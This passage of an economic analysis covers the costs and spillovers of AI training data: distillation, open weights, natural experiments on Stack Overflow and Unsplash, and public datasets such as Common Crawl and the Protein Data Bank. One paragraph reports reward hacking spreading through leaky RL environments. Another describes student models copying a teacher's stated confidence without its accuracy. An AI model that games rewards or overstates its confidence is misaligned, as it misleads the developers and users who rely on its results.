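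Copying a model's answers costs far less than commissioning data. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 20 billion tokens, which would cost $300,000 at $15 per million tokens, the price in Mechanize's calculation. Even answers ten times as long would cost $3 million, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic reportedly considered spending on RL environments. A competitor would still have to choose useful questions, discard bad answers and pay for its own training.

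The student's gain depends heavily on what it copies. In the ClinAlign pilot, imitation brought no lasting improvement on new questions. DeepSeek had much more success in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples, most of them showing the step-by-step reasoning of its own R1 model. It trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested them on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition. The copy trained with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0 percent of the problems, while the copy trained to imitate R1's examples solved 72.6 percent.

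DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could use its full reasoning, while an outside competitor may see only final answers or summaries. Still, the comparison suggests that a smaller model can learn more from a strong teacher than from its own trial and error. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to prefer imitation because reinforcement learning is hard to run at a large scale.

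None of these results measures how much of the benefit from a developer's data spending reaches its rivals. A student model benefits from everything that went into its teacher model, including free web text, computing power and better algorithms. If a student gains 25 points, the expert data might account for 20 of them or for two.

### Open release

Some developers give the skill away by publishing their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run or modify a model. Most Chinese labs do this. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the sharing site Hugging Face. Mercor, an American vendor, also benefited when it used a Chinese company's model in its own experiment to show that its tasks work.

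When a company publishes a model's weights, rivals get the model at once and nearly for free, but usually not the training data. The company has decided that the benefits to itself outweigh the help to competitors. The commission's report describes one such benefit: wide use leads to improvements, which lead to more use. Large spillovers from open models therefore don't prove that companies invest too little, though companies still have no reason to count the full value to everyone else.

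### Reliability and honesty in the student

A student model can copy the way its teacher model expresses confidence without acquiring the knowledge that justified it. Suppose a teacher's answers to a set of drug questions state 90 percent confidence, and 90 percent of them are correct. A smaller student trained on those answers might also state 90 percent confidence but be correct only 60 percent of the time.

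In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley found a similar gap when they trained open models to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters at first judged the imitations about as good as the original. Closer tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style far better than its factual accuracy and improved little on tasks that the copied examples did not cover well. Today's student models are larger and learn from better examples, so the size of the gap may have changed. But the finding is a reason to measure accuracy directly rather than rely on how convincing the answers look.

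Purchased and published tasks can also spread reward hacking, a form of cheating, to other developers' models. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that two-thirds of the RL environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their version histories, which invite reward hacking. They don't explain how they arrived at this figure, and they are seeking funding to audit such environments. Any developer that trains on the flawed tasks may reinforce this cheating, which could make its model less reliable.

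It is harder to tell whether a student model also learns honesty from its teacher, partly because generated data can carry traits that its content does not reveal, as experiments on honesty training have found. A subsidy that spread capability to many developers would not necessarily spread honesty.

### Protection and lead time

| Channel | What reaches the rival | Speed and cost to the rival | Main protection |
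|---|---|---|---|
| Resold tasks | The data | Quick; about a fifth to a quarter of the exclusive price | Exclusive contracts |
| Shared vendor | Know-how, perhaps a customer's priorities | With the next contract; included in its price | Vendor neutrality or in-house work |
| Breach | Possibly the data | Days; $1 million in the Mercor case | Security and the threat of lawsuits |
| Staff moves | Know-how | When the employee starts; salary and bonus | Confidentiality agreements |
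| Distillation | Some of the skill | After the model is available; perhaps $300,000 to $3 million for answers, plus training | Terms of use and lead time |
| Open release | The skill, sometimes the data | Immediate; almost free | None, by choice |

Secrecy works best for data that never leaves the developer, such as data from its users, because a rival can't buy the same records from a vendor. Kourabi and Patel say user data helped the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models without a large lab's resources.

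Terms of use can forbid customers from training competing models on a product's answers, but a developer has to detect violations and may have little power over a company abroad. American developers and the US government stepped up their efforts in November 2026, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

Lead time protects a developer even if copying is inevitable, because competitors can't distill a model until they have access to it. Suppose a dataset costs $50 million and brings in an extra $10 million a month until rivals catch up. The developer recovers its money if its lead lasts at least five months. With a three-month lead, it would lose $20 million, so it would not buy the data even if the total benefit to all developers far exceeded $50 million.

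Frontier post-training data is closest to a trade secret, which is valuable because competitors don't have it and which its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Tasks that a vendor sells to several developers are club goods. The skill a model gains from the data is harder to protect once the model is on sale, and it becomes more like a public good as rivals learn to reproduce it. Free-riding is therefore a stronger argument for subsidizing data whose effects rivals can copy quickly than for subsidizing expensive data in general.

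The missing measurement is the share of a dataset's benefit that passes to a student. A developer could train two copies of a teacher, only one of them with the dataset, and then distill each into an identical student using the same questions. The share that passes through would be

(S₁ − S₀) ÷ (T₁ − T₀)

where T₁ and T₀ are the teachers' scores with and without the dataset, and S₁ and S₀ are the scores of their students. If the dataset raised the teacher's score by 10 points and the student's by six, the share would be 60 percent. The test would need separate scores for accuracy and honesty, since one could pass through without the other. To turn the result into an estimate of underprovision, economists would also need to know how long copying takes in practice and how much revenue the original developer loses to it.

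## Natural experiments on data supply and open access

If AI companies can use material they didn't pay for, the people who make it may make less. Several researchers have looked for this effect with natural experiments, in which an event outside their control affects one group but not a similar one. If both groups were following the same trend before the event, the gap that opens between them afterward is a fair estimate of what the event caused.

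The same method can show whether people do more with data once it is open. The best evidence predates chatbots and comes from genetic data and satellite images.

### Photographers whose pictures became training data

In the summer of 2020, Unsplash, a free stock photography site with about 6 million images, released 25,000 of them for training AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares photographers whose work was included with those whose work wasn't. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterward, those whose work was included uploaded about 40 percent fewer new images than the others, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the university where one of the researchers works.

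The gap widened after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. Professionals cut back more than casual contributors, and people with more images in the dataset cut back more than those with fewer. The researchers didn't ask the photographers for their reasons, but the pattern is what one would expect if they were worried about their income. They had been giving the pictures away, so they lost no fees because of the release, but it may have made free exposure seem less worthwhile.

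Some of the missing pictures probably went to Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on its images. Affected photographers were three times as likely to join it. Their activity on Instagram didn't change significantly, so they weren't posting there instead. The 40 percent drop is therefore a loss to the open collection, and the number of pictures the photographers took may have fallen by less.

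The collection as a whole changed much less than the affected photographers did. Esade reports that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4 percent and increased repetition by 2.5 percent. One likely reason is that most uploads came from other people. For example, if the affected group had supplied 5 percent of new images, a 40 percent cut in its uploads would have removed only 2 percent of the total.

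It is hard to say what would happen if a company trained on everyone's work. Photographers outside the dataset may have become wary too, in which case the comparison understates the effect. But photographers in the dataset may have been reacting partly to being singled out.

### The fall in posts on Stack Overflow

Programmers ask and answer one another's questions on Stack Overflow without pay. Even without resentment, they had a reason to stop after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, because they could ask many of their questions to a chatbot trained partly on the site's old answers.

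Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because weekly posts had been falling by roughly 7,000 a year since 2016. To separate ChatGPT's effect from this trend, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four other sites. Two are its Russian version and a Chinese equivalent, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two are mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

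Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change on Stack Overflow and subtracts the change on the comparison sites over the same weeks. They measured posts in logarithms and estimated a gap of −0.163, which converts to a percentage as

1 − e^(−0.163) ≈ 0.15

Posting was 15 percent lower on average over the six months. The gap grew as people took up ChatGPT and settled at about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. The true effect was probably larger, because some Russian and Chinese users got around the restrictions. Questions alone fell by about 10 percent on average, but the statistical evidence for that fall is weaker.

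ChatGPT reduced good posts as well as bad ones. The votes that posts received barely changed, and experienced users cut back as well as beginners. Posts by people who had never posted before fell by 8 percent, compared with about 22 percent for those with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15 percent for those with more than 100. Among the more experienced users, answers fell more than questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that this is because answers bring less recognition when fewer people see them.

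Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a marked fall in questions, using the same months of the previous year as the comparison. They found no decline in Reddit's communities for programmers, which makes it less likely that programmers were posting less everywhere, for example because of layoffs. They attribute the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties. That is plausible, but another reason may be that people also go to Reddit for news and opinions, which ChatGPT was less able to replace.

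The two studies seem to disagree about newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose, which could mean newer users were leaving, while in the other study activity fell least among first-time posters. The definitions may explain part of the disagreement, because a first-time poster can have an old account after years of only reading.

Weekly posts had fallen to about 30,000 by May 2024. By then the comparison no longer worked, since capable models were available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics. Later studies mostly compare Stack Overflow with its own earlier trend, which is a weaker test because any other change to the site after 2022 counts as an effect of AI.

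### A larger share of fewer questions

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site until November 2025. They used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the Python programming language, after checking its grades on questions whose difficulty four human annotators agreed on. The share of basic questions fell from 33 percent before ChatGPT's release to 7 percent three years after it, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent.

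The share of hard questions can rise without an increase in their number if people post fewer other questions. Han and colleagues estimate that, across 30 programming languages, the total number of questions was about 80 percent below its earlier trend by the end of the period.

Suppose Python questions fell by the same 80 percent, leaving 200 of every 1,000 that programmers would otherwise have posted. Of the original 1,000, about 330 would have been basic and 150 advanced. Of the remaining 200, about 14 are basic and 108, or 54 percent, are advanced. The number of advanced questions has therefore dropped by more than a quarter, even though their share has more than tripled. That number would have grown only if the total had fallen by less than about 72 percent.

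The estimate of 80 percent extends a two-year trend three years into the future, so it could be fairly inaccurate. The rise in difficulty may also be smaller than the shares suggest. The complexity of the code in questions across 13 languages, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of difficulty, was only 4.9 percent above trend.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT. People who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers in the following year, but askers accepted a larger share of them. People who had mostly asked questions began answering more, but their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's more closely, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

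Kim and colleagues sort people by how much they answered in the year ending when ChatGPT appeared. People selected for answering a lot in one year tend to answer somewhat less in the next, so this design would make an ordinary decline look like an effect of ChatGPT. Repeating the analysis with an earlier year would show how much decline to expect. The higher acceptance rate could also come from weaker competition, because an answer is more likely to be accepted when fewer people reply.

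Language models may have written some of the remaining answers. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) counted uses of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore," in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites other than Stack Overflow. By the second quarter of 2023, use of these words was about 14 percent above trend. None of 1,000 lists of equally common ordinary words rose by more than about 7 percent. On the sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, use of the 56 words rose by about 29 percent relative to ordinary words, but it didn't rise on the most edited sites.

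Liu could not observe who used a chatbot, and people who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, so the result does not measure how many answers a model wrote. But it does mean that a count of posts could overstate the supply of new human material, particularly where authors seldom correct their posts.

### Gans's model of contributors

In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans argues that a fall in posts need not be alarming and that the answer to the title's question is "likely to be no." His argument depends on free-riding among the people who answer questions.

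When a contributor sees a question, they can answer it or leave it for someone else. Once it has an answer, every contributor gets a benefit αV, whoever wrote it. The person who writes it also gets a private reward u, such as reputation, and bears a cost of C + cᵢ. C is the general difficulty of the question and cᵢ is the extra cost to that particular person. If P is the chance that the next person to see the question will answer it, and δ is the value today of a benefit worth 1 that arrives one period later, a contributor is indifferent between answering and waiting at an extra cost ĉ where

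αV + u − (C + ĉ) = αV × δP ÷ (1 − (1 − P)δ)

The left side is the payoff from answering and the right side is the payoff from waiting. People with an extra cost below ĉ answer, and the others wait.

If AI handles all the easiest cases, the ones that reach the forum are harder, so the next person is less likely to deal with them and P falls. Waiting becomes less attractive, so contributors take on harder work than before. AI and people together therefore cover more cases than people alone did.

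Suppose, for illustration, that αV is 0.8, u is 0.1, C is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, with extra costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without AI, people answer when their extra cost is below 0.193. If AI answers everything below 0.1, people answer from 0.1 up to 0.246. Total coverage rises, but the range that people supply is about a quarter narrower than before.

This does not depend on the numbers. If ĉ is higher, the left side of the equation is lower, so P on the right must be lower too. In Gans's own model, AI therefore always makes a contributor less likely to answer. The optimistic conclusion is about the combined output of people and AI, but a developer that needs new human material is concerned with the human output alone.

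In the example, people stop answering once AI can handle extra costs up to 0.7. Gans accepts that new training data would then fall to zero but points out that users would still be better off, because AI would answer more than people ever did. That holds as long as the questions stay the same. When a new programming language appears, nobody has written the answers an AI would learn from, and Gans's model does not allow AI's abilities to shrink as a result.

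The rise in difficulty on Stack Overflow and the steeper declines in widely used languages, where AI had the most material to learn from, both fit the model well. The lower output of experienced users fits a part of the model that Gans doesn't emphasize. Two results fit less well. If fewer readers mean less recognition for a good answer, u has fallen, and Unsplash's photographers seem to have become less willing to contribute for other reasons. Gans allows for both possibilities and adds that a forum funded by advertising might lose so many visitors that it closes. He is also doubtful about paying contributors, because payment makes other people answer sooner, which gives each person more reason to wait.

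### Genes with and without restrictions

The race to sequence the human genome provides evidence on open access. Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera were both sequencing human genes. The public project put its results online for anyone to use. Celera let academics use its data for noncommercial research, but it charged companies and forbade users to share the data. Its restrictions on a gene no longer had any practical effect once the public project had sequenced the same gene, and by the end of 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's data.

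In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that for a time only Celera had sequenced with genes that were public from the start. She also followed Celera's genes as they became public. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and the development of products such as diagnostic tests by about 20 to 30 percent. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, although they lasted two years at most.

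Celera's genes might have been less promising, since public researchers had reason to start with the genes that interested them most. Following the same gene over time helps here, because a gene's biological importance doesn't change when a company loses control of it.

Bhaven Sampat and Williams then studied patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019) and got a different result. Gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research or products. They found this both by comparing genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and by using the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes whether a patent is granted partly a matter of luck.

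A possible explanation is that a patent has to disclose the invention, so other scientists could read the sequence even if they needed permission for some uses. Celera's contracts limited who could see and share the data. If that is right, keeping a dataset secret does more damage than publishing it and charging for commercial use. But patents and contracts differ in other ways, including how often their owners enforce them, and the two studies don't isolate the effect of disclosure.

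### Satellite images and gold

Abhishek Nagaraj's *The Private Impact of Public Data* (2022) looks at Landsat, a US program that began photographing the Earth from space in 1972. Its images show large geological features, such as faults, that help companies decide where to look for gold. Some regions got usable images years before others, largely because of technical failures and cloud cover. Nagaraj compared gold discoveries in regions that already had usable images with those in regions that did not yet have them.

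The images nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries and raised new entrants' share of the market from about 10 to 25 percent. Free or cheap images made more difference to smaller mining companies because established ones could already afford their own surveys.

Companies would presumably have found some of the deposits later without the images, so a doubled rate of discovery does not imply twice as much gold in the end. For those deposits, the benefit was an earlier discovery and a cheaper search, which is worth less than a discovery nobody would otherwise have made.

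### How much carries over to checked data

Unsplash and Stack Overflow depend on volunteers, while most of the expert data that developers buy comes from paid workers. A physician paid to write rubrics for AI training has no reason to stop because a model will learn from them. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about whether developers buy enough expert work.

The natural experiments are more relevant to the free material that expert work starts from. The ClinAlign questions and the SWE-rebench coding tasks, for example, both came from material already public. AI developers also got some free checking from Stack Overflow, where the person who asked a question could run the code and mark the answer that worked. If there is less of this material, developers will have to pay for more of the work.

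Chatbot companies may not be short of data, though. A programmer who asks a chatbot for help often tries the code and reports what went wrong, and the company may be able to keep that exchange. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as a shift of knowledge from the public to the private domain. The leading company could then have plenty of data while a new competitor has little. The 25 percent fall in public posts measures the loss to the open web, but nobody has published how much data the companies have gained.

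The gene and satellite studies measure what people did with data that already existed, so they support opening finished datasets more strongly than they support paying for new ones. Williams compared Celera's restrictions with a world in which the same genes had always been public, but Celera might not have sequenced them if it had expected no fees. A vendor that had to open its archive of medical questions might likewise commission fewer new ones.

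The 20 to 30 percent figure and the near doubling are also not reliable forecasts for AI. A gene sequence stays useful for decades and means the same thing to every laboratory, while practice tasks go out of date as models improve and vary in value between developers. The outcomes also differ, since more diagnostic tests and more gold are evidence that people used the data, but a developer could use an open medical dataset heavily without making its model much more accurate, let alone more honest.

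The change in who found gold may be the most useful parallel. Large AI developers can already commission their own expert data, as large mining companies could commission surveys. An open set of checked medical answers would probably help universities and small companies most, because they can't commission their own, so a study of only the leading models could miss much of the benefit.

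## The record of public datasets

Universities and small companies can already download trillions of words of training data for free. Public datasets vary in quality, from unchecked web pages to protein structures that experts have compared with laboratory measurements, and their funders had very different reasons for paying for them.

### Common Crawl's small budget

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that copies more than two billion web pages about once a month and lets anyone download them. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, four years after Google bought his previous company for $102 million, because he wanted others to have data that only large search companies could collect. Card's *Financing Common Crawl* uses tax filings to add up the donations. Elbaz's foundation gave about $4 million through 2022, and the only other donor was Microsoft, with $155,000.

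The $4 million spent on Common Crawl has probably affected AI as much as any spending of that size. Common Crawl says filtered copies of its archive supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published from 2019 to 2023 were trained on such copies.

The nonprofit spent about $1.33 million in 2024, up from $170,000 two years earlier, according to Grantable, a database built on tax filings. It copies roughly 24 billion pages a year, so it spends between five and six cents per thousand pages. One physician-checked ClinAlign question cost $2.16, enough to copy about 39,000 pages, though nobody checks those pages for accuracy. The true cost of the archive is higher than these figures because Amazon hosts it under a sponsorship program.

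AI companies contribute little compared with what they have gained. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. The article describes these gifts as a small fraction of the nonprofit's operating needs, which seems inconsistent with the tax filings, since the two gifts together equal 83 percent of its spending that year. Still, $250,000 would have paid for only about six minutes of Anthropic's computing in the second quarter of 2026.

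Permission now looks like a bigger problem than money. In June 2026, a trade body for American publishers told Common Crawl to stop copying its members' protected articles and delete the copies it already had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). More than 900 news sites had already joined Common Crawl's opt-out list through another trade association. Common Crawl says it works to meet removal requests, but that the size of the archive makes immediate deletion difficult.

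Macpherson and Tumadóttir say in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026) that owners are most likely to withhold the most valuable content. But Common Crawl points to a 2025 study in which obeying websites' crawling instructions hardly reduced models' general knowledge. Both could be true, since general facts appear on many pages and specialized reporting may appear on only one. Common Crawl's archive is still growing. The latest crawl, described in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), contains 2.2 billion pages, about a third of them from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before.

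### Turning pages and books into datasets

Developers have to filter a raw crawl before they can train on it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, built its FineWeb datasets by filtering Common Crawl. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on FineWeb-2, puts that dataset at about 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. FineWeb-Edu, another dataset in the series, keeps pages that a program rates as educational. The chip company Nvidia also made its Nemotron-CC dataset from Common Crawl.

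These companies can license their collections freely, but they don't own the pages inside. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *The Common Pile v0.1* by using only text in the public domain or under an open license. They collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books and computer code. Because people often repost work under licenses they had no right to grant, the team excluded sources with unreliable records and reviewed the 1,000 largest websites by hand. About a quarter of the material was left after they removed duplicates, bad scans and poor code.

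Common Corpus, from the Paris company Pleias, contains about two trillion tokens, with at least 10 billion in each of nine languages. In *Common Corpus* (2025), Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues describe software that corrects scanning errors and filters hateful passages out of old books. They relied partly on license records from OpenAlex, a catalog of research papers. Kandpal and colleagues had rejected OpenAlex as unreliable, so the two teams could disagree about whether anyone may copy a given document.

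Both teams checked whether the text was legal to use and readable, but not whether it was true, so a medical textbook from 1910 could pass every filter. Harvard's Institutional Books has the same limitation. Its 2025 release contains nearly a million public domain volumes (about 242 billion tokens) that Google had scanned years earlier.

The public data from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) covers the stages of training most fully. Its *Olmo 3* release includes pretraining text, example answers, preference data and graded prompts for reinforcement learning.

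| Dataset | Who paid | Known cost | Checking | Known users | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Elbaz, later also AI companies | $1.33 million in 2024, plus hosting | None for accuracy | Most models in Mozilla's sample | Monthly crawls; about 18 staff |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | Unpublished | Automatic filters | Many open models | Hugging Face |
| Nemotron-CC | Nvidia | Unpublished | Automatic filters | Nvidia and researchers | Nvidia |
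| Ai2's open data | Ai2's donors, Nvidia, US government | $152 million awarded in 2025, for models as well as data | Filters and graders | Olmo models | New data with new models |
| Common Pile | Mozilla, an investment firm, public research grants | Unpublished | Licenses, partly by hand | Comma models | Collected in late 2024 |
| Common Corpus | Pleias, French government, donors of computing | Unpublished | Licenses and scanning errors | Pleias models | Pleias and partners |
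| Institutional Books | Microsoft and OpenAI; Google paid for scanning | Unpublished | Copyright status and scan quality | Not documented | Harvard |
| Protein Data Bank | Governments and charities | About $7 million a year for the US center | Experts and measurements | AlphaFold and many laboratories | Permanent staff |

### Models trained on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues used their filtered data to train two versions of Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding to compare both versions with models of the same size trained on the same amount of mostly unlicensed text.

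| Model | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Five comparable models | 1 trillion | 48.6–54.5 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

Comma's good averages depend on its coding scores. Without the two coding tests, the one-trillion-token version averaged 58.9, behind four of the five comparable models. Those models were already old when Comma appeared, and Qwen3, trained on far more data, scored much higher. Comma was especially weak on everyday situations, probably because few personal blogs and hobby sites have open licenses. The second version was trained on no new text, only repetitions of the first version's data, in some cases up to 16 times.

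Pleias's results are weaker than its description of them. Langlais and colleagues say their models perform comparably to others of their size. On a multilingual grammar test, their 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 0.797, almost level with Google's Gemma 3 1B at 0.799. But on two tests of commonsense reasoning, where random guessing would score 0.5, it scored only 0.526 and 0.541, while Gemma scored about 0.59 on both.

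Comparisons between existing models mix the effects of data with those of design and training. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by training identical models on different datasets. With 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 0.57 on 11 tests, compared with 0.50 for the Comma data and 0.47 for the English part of Common Corpus. At this scale, restricting the data to openly licensed human writing clearly lowered scores.

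A third dataset seems to avoid that loss in performance. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a collection of mostly permissively licensed text, reports beating FineWeb-Edu, although Nezhurina and colleagues put it just behind, with a score of 0.56. It came that close because of two tests that reward practice with questions and instructions. On the other nine, it trailed 0.59 to 0.64. The collection also includes a lot of machine-written text, which Kandpal and colleagues had excluded because the law is unsettled on whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. The result is encouraging for developers who accept that risk, but it is little evidence of how well models could perform if trained only on openly licensed human writing.

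Nvidia's data did best on these tests, none of which measured honesty. The same model averaged 0.67 after training on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC's high-quality portion, compared with 0.60 for FineWeb-Edu. It matched SmolLM2, a well-known open model that used about 11 times as much computing.

### Why companies give data away

Nvidia earns most of its money from the chips that developers use to train and run models, so it can profit from data it gives away. Suppose a dataset costs $5 million to make and leads developers to buy an extra $20 million worth of chips. If half of that is profit, Nvidia earns $10 million, twice what the dataset cost, and has reason to publish it even if nobody else contributes. The economist Mancur Olson wrote in 1965 that a group can get a shared good if one member gains enough from it to pay the full cost. That member may still provide less of the good than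 would be best for the whole group.

Hosting companies have a similar motive. Processing Common Crawl takes a lot of computing power, and researchers may rent that power from Amazon because it already hosts the archive. Hugging Face sells hosting and other services, and free datasets bring people to its site.

Publishing data can also help a company recruit, because many researchers want others to see and use their work. If enough people adopt the company's formats and tools, outside research will fit its products better. A company that doesn't depend on selling models might also release data to weaken rivals that do. Companies rarely admit to this motive, so it is hard to say how common it is. But Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that public datasets act as a competitive floor for the data market, since few buyers will pay much for something they can nearly match for free.

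These motives suggest that companies won't release some kinds of data. A few thousand checked answers in a language with few speakers won't sell many chips, and correcting an old dataset attracts less attention than announcing a new one. Companies are also unlikely to release data that gives them a lead over competitors or mainly benefits people who aren't their customers.

Companies release some post-training data. Nvidia has published examples and reinforcement learning tasks along with its Nemotron models, which probably helps its customers more than its competitors. Developers that make their money from the models themselves have less reason to release such data.

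### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank is the strongest example of shared data checked by paid experts. It stores the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York opened it in 1971 with seven structures. Contributing was voluntary, and many scientists withheld their results because a structure could take years to work out and competitors could use it at once.

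In 1989, the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines for depositing structures. Over the following decade, leading journals and the US National Institutes of Health made deposit a condition of publication or funding. At first, authors could delay release for up to a year. Since 2008, scientists who work out a structure with X-rays have also had to submit the underlying measurements, so anyone can check whether the structure fits them.

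Staff scientists check each submission's chemistry, geometry and fit to the measurements, and many journals ask to see their report before publishing a paper. The review doesn't catch every problem. In 2009, the University of Alabama at Birmingham concluded that one of its researchers had probably fabricated about a dozen structures, some of which had been in the archive for years. Sharing the data helped expose them, because other crystallographers had noticed that it looked physically implausible.

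The US center of the Protein Data Bank has cost about $7 million a year, most of it from three federal agencies, and European and Asian funders support partner centers. The archive's managers estimate that determining a structure costs about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing the 200,000 structures it held in early 2023 would cost $20 billion, nearly 3,000 times the US center's annual budget. A developer that wanted only training data could spend less, because many entries are slight variations on the same protein. Still, checking and sharing the structures cost far less than the experiments, which governments and charities had mostly paid for already.

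DeepMind, which Google owns, used about 170,000 of these structures to train AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest, the organizers tested it on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, and its median score was 92.4 out of 100. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other teams had access to the same archive, so data alone doesn't explain AlphaFold's success, but DeepMind could hardly have commissioned that many structures itself. It later published more than 200 million predictions for anyone to use.

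The archive had several advantages. Journals and funders could insist on deposits because scientists wanted publication and grants. The experiments would have taken place even without the archive. Scientists could check an entry against physical measurements and agreed on a file format, and a good structure from 1985 is still correct today. Paid staff also decided what to accept. Williams (2026) argues in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that every successful project of shared production has some process for assessing contributions.

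General honesty data lacks most of these advantages. The right label depends on what the model represents as true as well as on the facts. "I'm not sure" may be honest from one model and dishonest from another, and a correct label may become wrong after the next round of training. The field has no agreed measure of honesty, and no journal can reject a developer for keeping its data secret. Checked answers to medical or legal questions are more like protein structures because experts can compare them with evidence, although someone has to revise them when the evidence or the law changes.

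### Government programs

Governments have announced much larger sums than the Protein Data Bank costs, but most of the money isn't for new, checked data. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to create the Genesis Mission, a platform that would combine federal scientific data with supercomputers and AI models. In December, the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, to cover computing, models and automated laboratories as well as data. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, mainly gives researchers computing time, along with access to models and existing datasets.

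The UK government committed more than £100 million in 2025 to a National Data Library, which is meant to make existing public data easier to use. Its OpenBind project is closer to the Protein Data Bank. OpenBind has up to £8 million in initial funding and aims to produce, within five years, 500,000 measurements of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. If that money covered everything, each measurement would cost at most £16. That is so low that the project probably either will need more money or is relying heavily on equipment that public funders have already bought.

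India's public data platform, AIKosh, opened in March 2025, and by late that year the government counted more than 3,000 datasets on it. The count includes many datasets that public bodies already held, and it doesn't measure quality. The government had allotted the platform about 2 billion rupees ($24 million), less than 2 percent of the budget for its national AI program, compared with 44 percent for computing.

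The European Commission's Data Union Strategy, published in November 2025, is a plan to widen access to data, partly through "data labs" that would help companies find and prepare it. *Europe's AI runs on web data it does not control* (Masanès, 2026) describes a declaration by 24 organizations that want public authorities to treat crawling, storing and indexing the web as infrastructure. Masanès says Europe is investing tens of billions of euros in computing but neither governs nor funds web data.

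The French government supported Common Corpus, and the EU helped pay for HPLT, a multilingual dataset whose English portion came close to FineWeb-Edu in Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison. The HPLT team started from pages that Common Crawl and the Internet Archive had collected, so the EU paid for filtering but depended on others for the crawl.

### What is still missing

Checked expert answers are scarce in all of these collections. Common Corpus contains no examples of following instructions, and Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't directly suitable for training on specific tasks. In the Common Pile's filtered text, datasets built for particular tasks take up about 3 of 1,838 gigabytes, and experts wrote or checked only some of those. Publishing expert tests such as HealthBench doesn't solve the shortage, because a test loses its value once developers train on it.

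The shortage is worse in small languages. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil model, describes two public Tamil instruction datasets made with leading commercial models. One was a translation of Alpaca, an English dataset. The translation's page offers a license that permits commercial use, but Alpaca's own license forbids it. Tamil has tens of millions of speakers, and many languages have far less data.

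German is much better off. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed text, although that is less than a tenth the size of Common Corpus. Mozilla Data Collective (2026), a platform for sharing datasets, has raised $5 million and lists material in more than 450 languages. Split evenly, that would be about $11,000 per language, enough for roughly 5,000 questions at the ClinAlign price.

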